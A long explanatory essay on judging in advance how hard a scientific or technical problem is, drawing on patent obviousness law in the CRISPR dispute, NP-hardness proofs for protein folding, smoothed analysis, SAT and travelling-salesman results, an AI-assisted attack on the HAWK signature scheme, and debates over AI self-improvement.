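Even a short delay doesn't mean people expected the success. By his own later account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He knew about the engines as well as anyone, but he also knew how badly that summer's glider tests had gone.

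Dating the last prerequisite also relies on hindsight. Marginal Revolution's examples come from a project in which Potter had the AI model Claude assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not have. But Claude had information about which parts the successful version used, and a list of prerequisites drawn up that way leaves out whatever a different design might have needed. It may also miss a prerequisite that is easy to overlook. For example, sailors needed telescopes to read naval flag signals at a distance, though it seems at first that any ancient fleet could have used them.

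Jason Crawford gives that example in his Roots of Progress article *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*. He measures the delay from the point when an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for, then allows for the time people take to have the idea, find money and work through failures. A wait of several decades was normal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Crawford could not immediately think of a delay that this model fails to explain. One reader fairly objected that a model with so many possible causes of delay can explain anything.

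Crawford sets a stricter standard for claims that an invention *had* to wait for a particular part. The example on The Roots of Progress is the computer, which needed the vacuum tube, an electronic switch and amplifier dating from 1907. People badly wanted fast calculation, and several had built working machines without tubes, but these were measurably too slow. Tubes then made them about a thousand times faster. Few inventions have such clear evidence of what held them back. Anton Howes, a historian of invention, looked for whatever had delayed the flying shuttle, a device from 1733 that sped up weaving. According to The Roots of Progress, he found no technical, economic, legal or social barrier.

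### Failures, money and words

Before Cyrus McCormick first ran his mechanical reaper in 1831, inventors in England and Scotland had tried more than 30 times in 45 years to build one. Someone writing in 1830 could have taken this as proof of strong demand or as a warning that the problem was too hard. Past failures should lower the estimate for the next attempt only if their cause remains. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, but the materials of the time almost certainly ruled out a working one. His failure was poor evidence about what Bell Laboratories could do with better materials twenty years later.

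Spending shows what people thought was worth trying, which depends on the payoff as well as the chance of success. If an experiment costs $50,000 and success would be worth $10 million, the expected return exceeds the cost at any probability of success above 0.5%. People can therefore invest heavily in a field even when nearly all of them expect to fail.

Written statements come closer to recording expectations, but people have reasons to overstate or understate what they expect, so a statement's date and purpose matter as much as its wording. Scientists hedge in journal papers, where reviewers punish overconfidence, and sound more hopeful in press releases. After a success, they may remember more doubt than they felt, because doubt makes a better story.

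### The questions patent law asks

Patent courts weigh all this evidence under fixed tests. As in Mandel's experiment on hindsight, the question is whether the invention would have been obvious to a "person of ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary worker who knows the published literature and can do the field's routine work but is not especially inventive. Since a 1966 Supreme Court decision, American courts have determined what was already known, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled this person is.

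An invention may be obvious because it was "obvious to try". In 2007 the Supreme Court said this is enough when there is a need or market pressure to solve a problem, the field has a limited number of identified and predictable solutions, and trying one of them leads to the expected success. An invention would not qualify as obvious to try if there were a thousand possible approaches and no guide to the right one.

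The skilled person must also have had a reasonable expectation of success. This means less than certainty, and courts have never put a number on it. They decide largely by comparing the case with earlier ones. In one case, a federal appeals court found a reasonable expectation where scientists already knew of a protein and had a five-step method for copying its gene. In another, the same court found one where chemists had only a few reaction conditions to adjust and knew that low concentrations of one ingredient worked best.

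A long-felt need and other people's failures to meet it count as evidence against obviousness. If a whole industry wanted a solution for years and failed to find it with the same tools the inventor had, the solution was probably not obvious. This evidence is much weaker if the invention came soon after a new tool that earlier inventors lacked. Courts also treat simultaneous invention as relevant to obviousness but not decisive alone, according to a list of precedents in Midpage's *University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc* (2018).

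The European Patent Office asks whether the skilled person *would* have arrived at the invention, expecting some benefit, not just whether they *could* have. A chemist could mix any two compounds, but would mix a particular pair only if something in the literature suggested it. European law makes an exception, important for laboratory science, when the literature suggests an approach and testing it takes only routine work. The skilled person would then "try and see", and the invention can be obvious even though nobody could predict the result.

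### CRISPR in plant and animal cells

CRISPR-Cas9 is a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A piece of RNA guides the protein Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, which Cas9 then cuts. In June 2012, Martin Jinek, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues reported that they had simplified the system and used it to cut DNA at chosen places in a test tube. The most valuable use was in eukaryotic cells, which include those of plants and animals. Within months, six laboratories had made it work in them, including Feng Zhang's at the Broad Institute and Doudna's.

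The University of California and its partners said that Broad's patents on eukaryotic cells covered an obvious next step. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Decision on Motions* (2017) rejected this. The board gave most weight to what scientists had said near the time, on the principle that such statements beat testimony prepared for a lawsuit. These are some of the statements it considered:

| Source | What it said about eukaryotic cells or gene editing | Side that used it |
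|---|---|---|
| Jinek, Doudna, Charpentier and colleagues, paper, 2012 | The results raise the "exciting possibility" of a simple editing tool | California |
| Doudna, in a news article, June 2012 | Editing is "now a very real possibility" | California |
| Dana Carroll, commentary, 2012 | There is "no guarantee" that Cas9 will work on DNA as eukaryotic cells package it, but it is "well worth a try" | Broad |
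| Jinek, Doudna and colleagues, paper, 2013 | It had not been known whether the bacterial system would function there | Broad |
| Kent Golic, article, 2013 | It was "immediately obvious" that such a system might be repurposed | California |
| Doudna, in a college magazine, 2014 | "We weren't sure" that it would work there | Broad |

Carroll, a biochemist, was California's own expert witness. His commentary gave specific reasons for doubt, such as the possibility that enzymes in the cell would break down the pairing of RNA and DNA that Cas9 depends on. Under questioning, he said he had been describing possible explanations in case the system failed. The board replied that neither "no guarantee" nor words like "possibility" and "could" amounted to an expectation of success. It also gave weight to the inventors' own doubts, since ordinary scientists would have been even less sure.

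The statements in the table are good evidence that nobody was certain, but much weaker evidence about how likely success was. A scientist who thought Cas9 had an 80% chance of working in human cells could honestly have written every one of them. The two clearest expressions of doubt from Doudna's side date from 2013 and 2014, after the experiments had succeeded. Carroll's commentary is the best document in the set because he wrote it before the results were out and listed mechanisms that other scientists could check.

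Both sides also cited earlier efforts to move bacterial systems into eukaryotic cells. California pointed to systems that scientists had moved, but Patent Docs' *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB in Appeal of CRISPR Interference* (2018) reports that the board saw too little in common between them to support a general expectation of success. According to Knobbe Martens, the board was more persuaded by Broad's evidence of systems that were difficult to move.

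California's most striking evidence was that so many groups succeeded so quickly. The board took the number of groups as proof of motivation, which nobody disputed, and said that a large reward can lead people to try an experiment with very poor odds. It added that requiring a reasonable expectation of success would mean nothing if running an experiment were enough to prove that scientists had one.

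The board was right about this, as a calculation shows. Suppose that in June 2012 there was a 60% chance that Cas9 could work in eukaryotic cells at all. If it could, each of five well-equipped laboratories had a 50% chance of getting it to work within a year. The chance that at least one would succeed was 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 58%. A hundred more laboratories could not have raised it above 60%, because they would all have been testing the same fact about Cas9, unlike ten teams with independent chances. Six quick successes show that the work was easy for a good laboratory once Cas9 turned out to be suitable, but they are weak evidence of how likely its suitability had looked beforehand. The groups also started from the same published result, so it is unsurprising that they finished close together.

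In 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, upheld the board's decision, including its finding that a skilled person "would not have had a reasonable expectation of success" (Venable, 2018). The court considered only whether the board had substantial evidence for that finding, and Akin Gump attributes the outcome entirely to this standard of review. The court's ruling is therefore not a second, independent judgement of the odds.

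### Ordinary scientists and leading laboratories

The first case did not decide who had invented the eukaryotic version. In a second case, California tried to show that its scientists had the complete idea first, citing a notebook page from 1 March 2012 with a sketch of the system and the words "target DNA in mammalian cell". In patent law, an idea is complete when someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research. The second case therefore also depended on how hard the step from test tube to cell had looked to a typical scientist.

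The board first ruled for Broad, relying heavily on messages in which California's scientists doubted their own experiments. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit set aside that part of the ruling. Sheppard Mullin's *PTAB Overly Relied On Statements Of Doubt In Determining Conception* (2026) explains that inventors can have a complete idea and still worry about whether it works. Their doubts matter only if they led the inventors to change the idea in substance. The court also told the board to consider routine methods and the success of other laboratories.

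California had strong witnesses on both points. Rodolphe Barrangou, a CRISPR researcher who heard Doudna's colleagues present their results on 21 June 2012, testified that he and his colleagues had all expected the system to work in eukaryotes, and that the real question was whether it could work better than existing editing tools. Erik Sontheimer, who also attended, called the step straightforward. Both were recalling their expectations years after the outcome, so hindsight could have made them remember being more confident than they were.

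The board ruled for Broad again on 26 March 2026. Writing for the board in *Decision on Priority*, Katz (2026) accepted that routine techniques existed but found that an ordinary scientist with a doctorate would have needed extensive research to succeed with them. The laboratories that succeeded quickly had special equipment and experience, and Zhang had worked on CRISPR since 2011. Katz also noted that four of the successful groups did not cite their own earlier gene-editing papers as the source of their methods. This is weak evidence, because scientists often don't cite sources for routine methods, but California had the burden of proof.

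In May 2026 the California side filed notice of another appeal, according to Mondaq's *PTAB Reaffirms Broad’s Priority In CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*. WSGR's *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (2026) reports that related disputes with other claimants, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, were still on hold in April, and that ownership could take several more years to settle.

The distinction between ordinary and leading laboratories makes sense for a patent, but it makes the ruling a limited guide to foreseeability. In the invented example above, suppose an ordinary laboratory has a 10% chance of success if Cas9 is suitable, instead of 50%. Its overall chance is then 6%, while the chance that at least one of the five leading laboratories succeeds is still 58%. A court could rightly find that an ordinary scientist had no reasonable expectation of success, even though an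 informed observer should have thought it more likely than not that somebody would succeed within the year.

The board's judges also knew the outcome, so hindsight probably pushed them towards California's side in 2017. They still found for Broad, which makes their finding somewhat more credible.

Patent cases are also biased toward success, because people go to court over inventions that worked and turned out to be worth money. No judge can correct this bias from inside a case. If Cas9 had failed in human cells, nobody would have spent years arguing about who thought of it first, and the hopeful statements of 2012 would have been forgotten. The precedents on reasonable expectation come almost entirely from inventions that succeeded, so a court can't use them to judge how often equally promising ideas fail. For CRISPR, the most useful missing data are how many bacterial systems scientists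 had tried to move into eukaryotic cells before 2012, including unpublished attempts, and what share worked.

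## Worst-case difficulty and the cases that actually arise

In 1993, one issue of the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology* carried two proofs that versions of protein folding are NP-hard, which could have made a biologist in 2018 pessimistic about predicting protein structures. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method is fast on all instances of one. Both proofs concern a different problem from the one in CASP, so AlphaFold 2 did not refute them.

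### What an NP-hardness proof shows

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n⁵. A method that takes exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps, soon becomes impractical as n grows. Unger and Moult (1993), in *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem*, compare the two for an input of size 100 on a machine that performs a million steps a second. The n⁵ method finishes in under three hours, while the 2ⁿ method needs more than 10¹⁶ years.

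NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether a road map contains a route that visits every city exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, even if finding one isn't. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, a mathematician shows how to translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem quickly into an instance of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then give a fast method for the known one, and through it for everything in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

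If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness proof rules out a method that is fast and correct on every instance, but a method could still be fast on every instance that anyone cares about.

The proof is also about what happens as instances grow without limit, but most proteins have only a few hundred amino acids. For a chain of n = 400 amino acids, a method that takes 1.01ⁿ steps would need about 54 steps, while one that takes 1.1ⁿ would need about 4 × 10¹⁶. Both methods are exponential, so an NP-hardness proof doesn't distinguish between them.

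Finally, most such proofs concern exact answers. In protein folding, the exact answer is the shape with the lowest energy, and a shape with slightly higher energy counts as a failure. But biologists were delighted with predictions that were off by a few ångströms.

### Levinthal's count

A simpler argument for the difficulty of folding goes back to the biologist Cyrus Levinthal in 1969. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions relative to its neighbours, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A protein that tried ten trillion of them every second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all. *Complexity of Protein Folding* (Fraenkel, 1993) uses eight positions per amino acid, which raises the number of shapes to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Yet real proteins typically fold in about a second or less.

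This count rules out only blind search. A hundred books on a shelf can stand in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, far more than the number of shapes in either version of the count. A librarian can still put them in alphabetical order with fewer than 600 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates a huge number of orders.

The same can be true of a chain with 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. If the energy of each amino acid depended only on its own position, 300 checks would be enough to find the best shape. If it also depended on the position of the next amino acid, a standard technique called dynamic programming would find the best shape from 891 energies, nine for each of the 99 neighbouring pairs.

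Real folding is harder because amino acids far apart on the chain can touch, so a choice at position 12 can affect the best choice at position 80. Counting the possible folds doesn't show whether some clever method can cope with this. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* points out that, without further analysis, nobody can rule out a method of finding the lowest energy that is more selective than trying everything. The NP-hardness proofs were meant to supply that analysis.

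### Proofs about simplified proteins

Unger and Moult place the chain of amino acids on a three-dimensional grid. Each amino acid fills one cell, no two share a cell, and consecutive ones occupy touching cells. Every pair of amino acids contributes to the energy according to their types and the distance between them. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest total energy.

Unger and Moult translate an older NP-hard problem into the problem of finding a protein's best fold. The older problem is to arrange n items in a row so that items with strong ties end up close together. Unger and Moult turn each item into an amino acid and join consecutive items with loops of dummy units that have no effect on the energy. The loops are long enough for the items to line up in any order. The energy rule gives a prohibitive penalty to any item off the line, so the best fold also gives the best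 row.

The resulting chains are very different from real proteins. For ten items, the chain has 298 units, 288 of which are dummies. Each item can be a different type of amino acid, so a large instance needs far more than the twenty standard types. The energy rule also changes from instance to instance, whereas the same physics applies to all real proteins.

Fraenkel's model, also from 1993, has electric charges of +1, −1 or 0 at points on a grid, with rigid links between some of them. The older problem is three-dimensional matching, such as choosing from a list of allowed combinations of teacher, room and hour so that each teacher, room and hour appears exactly once. Fraenkel builds a structure from parts called the bed, the pillows and the rods, and the rods fit into the bed at the lowest energy only if a perfect matching exists. This "protein" is a branching framework instead of a chain,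 and its links may overlap.

Later proofs removed some of these oddities. Nayak, Sinclair and Zwick write in *Spatial codes and the hardness of string folding problems* that all earlier results of this kind needed an unlimited number of amino acid types, while theirs needed only a fixed number. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues reduced the number to two in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998). They used the hydrophobic-hydrophilic model, in which a chain of water-avoiding and water-loving beads lies on a flat grid, and the best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding beads. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the three-dimensional version NP-hard the same year.

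The 1998 results are harder to dismiss, because the energy rule is fixed and loosely resembles a real force. The model still leaves out the shapes of the amino acids and most of the forces between them. Mathematicians also designed the hard sequences, and natural selection would not have favored proteins that couldn't fold properly.

Accepting a good fold instead of the best one makes the problem easier only up to a point. In the two-dimensional version of this model, fast methods can guarantee at least a quarter of the maximum number of contacts. But Nayak and colleagues also showed that, for the models they studied, it is NP-hard to guarantee a certain level of accuracy short of the optimum.

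The hardness of Unger and Moult's simple model doesn't imply that more realistic models must be even harder, although they argued that it does. Adding detail can make a problem harder, but realism also restricts which instances can occur, and a restricted problem can be much easier than the general one. Their model allows any set of forces between any types of unit, while only one set occurs in nature.

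Their other main conclusion has held up better. Since no efficient process is guaranteed to find the lowest energy in general, they suggested that a protein doesn't search for it, and that its natural shape need not have the lowest energy, although in many proteins it may. CASP entrants have to match the measured shape, whatever its energy. John Moult, who co-wrote the paper, helped to start CASP the following year, so he evidently didn't think he had proved prediction hopeless.

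### Averages and small disturbances

If worst cases are a poor guide, an obvious alternative is to study the average case over a problem class. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) calls such a class a distributional problem because it includes a distribution, which specifies how often each instance arises.

Even with a distribution, "fast on average" is hard to define. Suppose a method is fast on all 2⁵⁰ inputs of some length except one, which takes 2⁵⁰ steps. That input adds only one step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, the same method takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps on that input, which adds 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, to the average. The median is no better, because it is low even for a method that is fast on 70% of inputs and impractically slow on the other 30%.

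The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a definition that avoids both problems. A method is fast on average if the probability that it takes more than T steps is at most p(n)/Tᶜ, where p is a polynomial and c is some constant above zero. This allows for very slow instances, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be.

Nobody has shown that NP-hard problems must be hard in this sense. Mathematicians would like to prove that if P ≠ NP, then some problem in NP is hard on average for some realistic distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan review results showing that certain types of proof can't establish this.

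The question was still open in October 2026, when Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, studied a version of it for a larger family of problems that includes NP. The best earlier result, by Shuichi Hirahara, is that if the whole family is easy on average, its worst cases take at most about 2 to the power n/log n steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which is only slightly better than exponential. Goldberg and colleagues prove that closing the gap is equivalent to settling a question about how well short programs can reproduce strings of data, and that a broad class of standard techniques can't settle it. So anyone who argues that a problem's typical instances must be hard because the problem is NP-hard is assuming something that specialists have been unable to prove.

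Averages can also mislead, because random instances may look nothing like real ones. The standard example is the simplex method, which has been used to solve linear programs since the late 1940s. A linear program asks for the best value of a quantity such as profit, within limits on things such as labour and materials. These limits define a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the result as it goes. In 1972 mathematicians published instances on which it visits exponentially many corners. Companies kept using it because it was quick on their own problems.

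Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain this. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* compares it with the two older measures, worst-case and average-case running time. Here T(x) is the running time on instance x, r is random noise (or, for the average case, a random instance), and σ is the noise level.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | max over x of T(x) | The time on the slowest instance of a given size |
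| Average case | mean over r of T(r) | The mean time on instances drawn from a chosen distribution |
| Smoothed | max over x of the mean over r of T(x + σ‖x‖r) | The mean time after slight random changes to an instance, for whichever instance makes this mean largest |

If an algorithm's smoothed running time is low, hard instances are isolated, and a small random change to a hard instance nearly always makes it easy. Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time.

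Their first bound was technically polynomial, but Bach and Huiberts (2025) report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that it grew as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n limits. For 100 variables, 1,000 limits and σ = 0.01, that comes to 10⁴²⁸, ignoring constant factors. Bach and Huiberts's own bound, which counts moves between corners, grows as σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) log(n)^(7/4), or about 10⁸ for the same numbers. The second bound came 24 years after the first. In practice, the number of moves grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

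Even the improved bound may not explain why the method works. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most real linear programs are non-zero, while adding random noise makes all of them non-zero. The entries can also depend on each other in ways that noise destroys. In one well-known practical problem, changing certain entries by as little as 0.1% made the original solution violate one of the constraints by 150% on average. Bach, Black and colleagues propose starting from how the software works and the problems its users give it.

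Simplex users had timed the method on thousands of their own problems, and those timings were better evidence of how it would perform on the next one than the 1972 worst-case theorem was.

### Satisfiability and the travelling salesman

Satisfiability, or SAT, was the first problem proved to be among the hardest in NP. The task is to choose true or false for each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds. A typical condition, called a clause, is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

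The difficulty of a random satisfiability problem with three variables per clause depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. At two clauses per variable, there are usually so many solutions that a program soon finds one. At twenty, contradictions tend to appear early. Near 4.27, large random instances switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one, and running times peak. A program may have to set many variables before reaching a contradiction caused by an early choice. Near this ratio, an instance with several hundred variables can be too large for a program to prove that it has no solution.

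Instances from applications can be thousands of times larger and still easy. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes tests that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 on planning problems, such as scheduling satellites' work, translated into SAT. One problem had 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses. Rintanen's program solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without undoing a choice. Rintanen calls such sizes extreme, and the problems came from planning competitions, but programs that check software and computer chips also routinely solve large SAT instances. In these problems, setting a few variables usually forces the values of many others.

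The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The largest instance solved exactly by 2006 has 85,900 cities, which are points on a computer chip. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. A program called Concorde solved it by using linear programming to calculate a length that no tour can be shorter than, then raising this limit until it equalled the length of the best tour found so far. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

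Finding a nearly shortest tour takes much less computation than finding the shortest one. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

Concorde set its record on an instance of the NP-hard traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, but it can be very slow on much smaller ones. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong later designed instances to defeat it, and one with only 200 cities took several days, more than a million times as long as an ordinary instance of that size. The number of cities would have been little help in predicting either result without knowing where the cities came from.

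*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms (2012)* collects theoretical limits on methods that are usually right. One known limit is that, unless P = NP, no fast method for SAT can keep its number of errors on inputs of length n below a fixed power of n for every n. But a method can still be very accurate within this limit. A method that failed on 100⁵ of the roughly 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits would be wrong about once in 10²⁰ cases.

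### Problems built to be hard

Cryptographers need codes that are hard to break for nearly all keys, not just a few, because users get their keys at random. Cryptography therefore depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that without them, tasks such as encryption and electronic signatures would be impossible. Since designers decide how keys are made, they can aim for instances that are nearly all hard. Success in solving SAT and the travelling salesman problem is therefore no reason to expect success in breaking well-made codes.

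However, nobody has proved that any particular code is hard to break in this way. Cryptographers trust a code mainly because capable people have attacked it and failed.

In July 2026 an attack on HAWK showed how such trust can fail. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depended on how hard it is to recognise that two regular grids of points in many dimensions are the same grid seen from different angles.

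Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It exploits a symmetry in HAWK's grid. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would help an attacker, but they had not established whether anyone could do so.

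The new attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, and doubling the key length would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it. The attack doesn't affect other schemes based on such grids.

A review that finds no flaws is reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers searched thoroughly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new scheme has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that reviewers would find an existing flaw 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 15%. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that too few people have studied even the older problems behind public-key codes for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

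There had also been warnings about HAWK in particular. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one, thinks only a modest step was missing, though that is easier to see now that someone has taken it. A person also reached similar results later the same week, but the news that an attack existed was already out, so this is weaker evidence that the attack was within human reach.

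### Naam's argument and Gwern's reply

Some writers have used complexity theory to forecast AI progress as a whole. By early 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam had used it to argue against the idea that an AI could improve itself into a vastly superior intelligence almost overnight. His main evidence, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, was that interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Protein folding was one of his examples. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules was still hard.

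Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is an n² problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. An AI twice as able as the team that built it could then make a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain would be the square root of that factor, or 19%, and so on. The gains multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which never exceeds 2. In the original version, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes it, the successor was only 70% as intelligent as its designer. Gwern objected that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's updated figures avoid that objection.

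The ceiling at 2 comes from Naam's assumption that each generation does one fixed round of work, not from n². Suppose the problem is just as difficult but research accumulates, so that reaching intelligence I takes a total of I² units of research, and the AI does I units a year. Then d(I²)/dt = I, which gives dI/dt = 1/2, so intelligence rises at a steady rate with no ceiling. If a smarter AI also gets proportionally more computers, so that it does I² units a year, then dI/dt = I/2 and growth is exponential.

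A post from Princeton's CITP assumes instead that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, which makes growth only slightly faster than linear. The calculation is sound, but nobody has measured which assumption is right. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a string of probabilities that nobody knows well enough.

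Gwern rebuilds the complexity argument as a chain of premises and attacks nearly all of them:

| Premise | Gwern's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult. | The proofs usually assume exact answers, worst cases and fully general methods. An agent can approximate, specialise, use randomness or change the task. |
| 2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. | Gwern has no separate reply, but the large SAT and travelling salesman instances count against it. |
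| 3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. | Better code and special hardware can give enormous speedups, and a powerful agent can get more computers. |
| 4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards. | In a competition, a small advantage can win the whole prize. |
| 5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term effects. | Small advantages add up over many decisions. |
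| 6. Since each AI has only small effects, all AIs together do too. | Anyone can copy software, so there could be millions or billions of AIs. |

The reply to premise 1 is the most important, and the evidence from SAT, the simplex method and the travelling salesman problem supports it. The reply to premise 3 is weaker. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle instances only about 20 units larger. If the best method takes n² steps, the same computer can handle instances a thousand times larger. Gwern's speedups therefore matter a great deal for n² problems but very little for 2ⁿ problems, unless the better agent also finds a better method.

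Gwern's example for premise 5 is chess. In 2016 the program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. The usual formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. But chess is a contest with one winner, whereas a drug company that searches slightly more molecules than its rivals may gain only slightly more.

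Naam's argument depends on all of these premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. But even if this argument for slow progress fails, that isn't evidence that progress will be fast. Gwern concludes only that we can infer little from complexity classes about what humans or AIs can achieve.

Protein folding turned out to be a bad example for Naam to choose, although the underlying claim was true. Calculating the behaviour of every electron in a large molecule is as impractical now as it was in 2014, but AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without doing that calculation.

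### Questions to ask about a hardness result

Anyone who cites a hardness result in a forecast should first be able to answer these questions:

1. **Is the problem in the proof the one that people want solved?** The folding proofs are about finding the lowest energy in a simplified model, and CASP asks for a measured shape.

2. **Where do the instances come from?** A code designer picks hard ones on purpose. A delivery company's customers don't choose their addresses to make the route difficult.

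3. **How large are the instances, and how does the measured running time grow over that range?** Timings on real cases are better evidence than the category the problem belongs to.

4. **How accurate does the answer have to be?** A tour that is 0.05% too long is fine for a delivery company, while a code-breaker with a nearly correct key usually has nothing. Prediction can also be hard for reasons unrelated to NP. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely buys only about 20 more days.

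5. **Does the limit apply to every possible method?** In Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, the first question for a forecaster is whether a theory such as thermodynamics rules out the goal itself. A law of physics blocks every route, but an NP-hardness proof leaves open any route that avoids the general problem, including training on cases that people have already solved.

6. **If the hardness is a conjecture, who has tried to disprove it, and for how long?** Near misses matter here as well as failures.

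7. **What would the forecast be without the hardness result?** A biologist who correctly set aside the folding proofs in 2018 would have lost one reason to say "never", but would still have needed a reason to say "by 2020".

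## What nature's success shows about a problem's difficulty

Proteins fold by themselves in every living cell, and evolution has produced a huge variety of working proteins. This is a possible reason for optimism about protein folding, and Yudkowsky has long argued that facts like these showed in advance that the problem was solvable.

### The argument from mutations

Yudkowsky gave a compact version of the argument in an online discussion in 2013. Another participant had raised the possibility that folding was, in the worst case, like a secure hash. This is a function that turns a text into a short, random-looking code, for instance to protect a password. Changing one letter of the text changes the whole code, so anyone who wants a text with a particular code can do little better than try texts at random. With the unstated steps filled in, Yudkowsky's reply is:

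1. If folding behaved like a secure hash, changing one amino acid would produce a shape unrelated to the old one.
2. A protein with an unrelated shape would almost never do the old job slightly better.
3. Evolution improves proteins largely through small mutations, so it could not have improved them in such a world.
4. Evolution has improved them.
5. Folding therefore doesn't behave like a hash. Similar sequences mostly have similar shapes, and the space of sequences is "highly regular".
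6. A capable enough intelligence can use this regularity to predict or design proteins without trying every possibility.

The argument is sound as far as step 5. A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it by one substitution. Suppose one random sequence in 100 billion can do a particular job. If folding scrambled sequences the way a hash scrambles text, the chance that a working protein had even one working neighbour would be about one in 50 million. But in laboratory experiments, a large share of the neighbours still work, often more than half.

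Step 6 is much weaker, because evolution works without predicting a protein's shape. A cell makes the mutant protein, the protein folds, and the mutation spreads if the organism does well. This trial and error requires only that some small changes help, whereas someone who has only the sequence must work out what each change does. Fast folding also doesn't imply fast computation. Simulations typically advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so a protein that folds in one second would take 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, each of which requires calculating the forces on thousands of atoms.

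Similar protein sequences tend to fold into similar shapes, but this is also little help in predicting the shape of a very different sequence. Suppose, generously, that each of the 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank revealed the shape of every sequence that matches it at 40% or more of its positions. For chains of 100 amino acids, the archive would cover about one possible sequence in 10²⁰. Prediction can work only if the sequences people care about resemble ones with known structures, or if a method learns rules that also hold for sequences that don't.

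Even proteins that differ by one substitution can behave very differently. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, discuss GB98-T25I, an engineered protein that switches between a bundle of three helices and a fold with four strands and one helix. Scientists know of no such switching in the version without the T25I substitution, or in a version with one further substitution.

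In 2013 Yudkowsky also said that folding can't be NP-hard, because nothing that physically happens can be. This misapplies the term, since NP-hardness is a property of a whole class of problem instances, not of a physical event. For example, finding the shortest network that connects a set of pegs is NP-hard in general. A soap film often forms that network when there are only a few pegs, but with many pegs it tends to settle into a longer one.

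### What Yudkowsky forecast, and when

The forecast that Yudkowsky dates to 2008 is in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The passage already appears in a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006).

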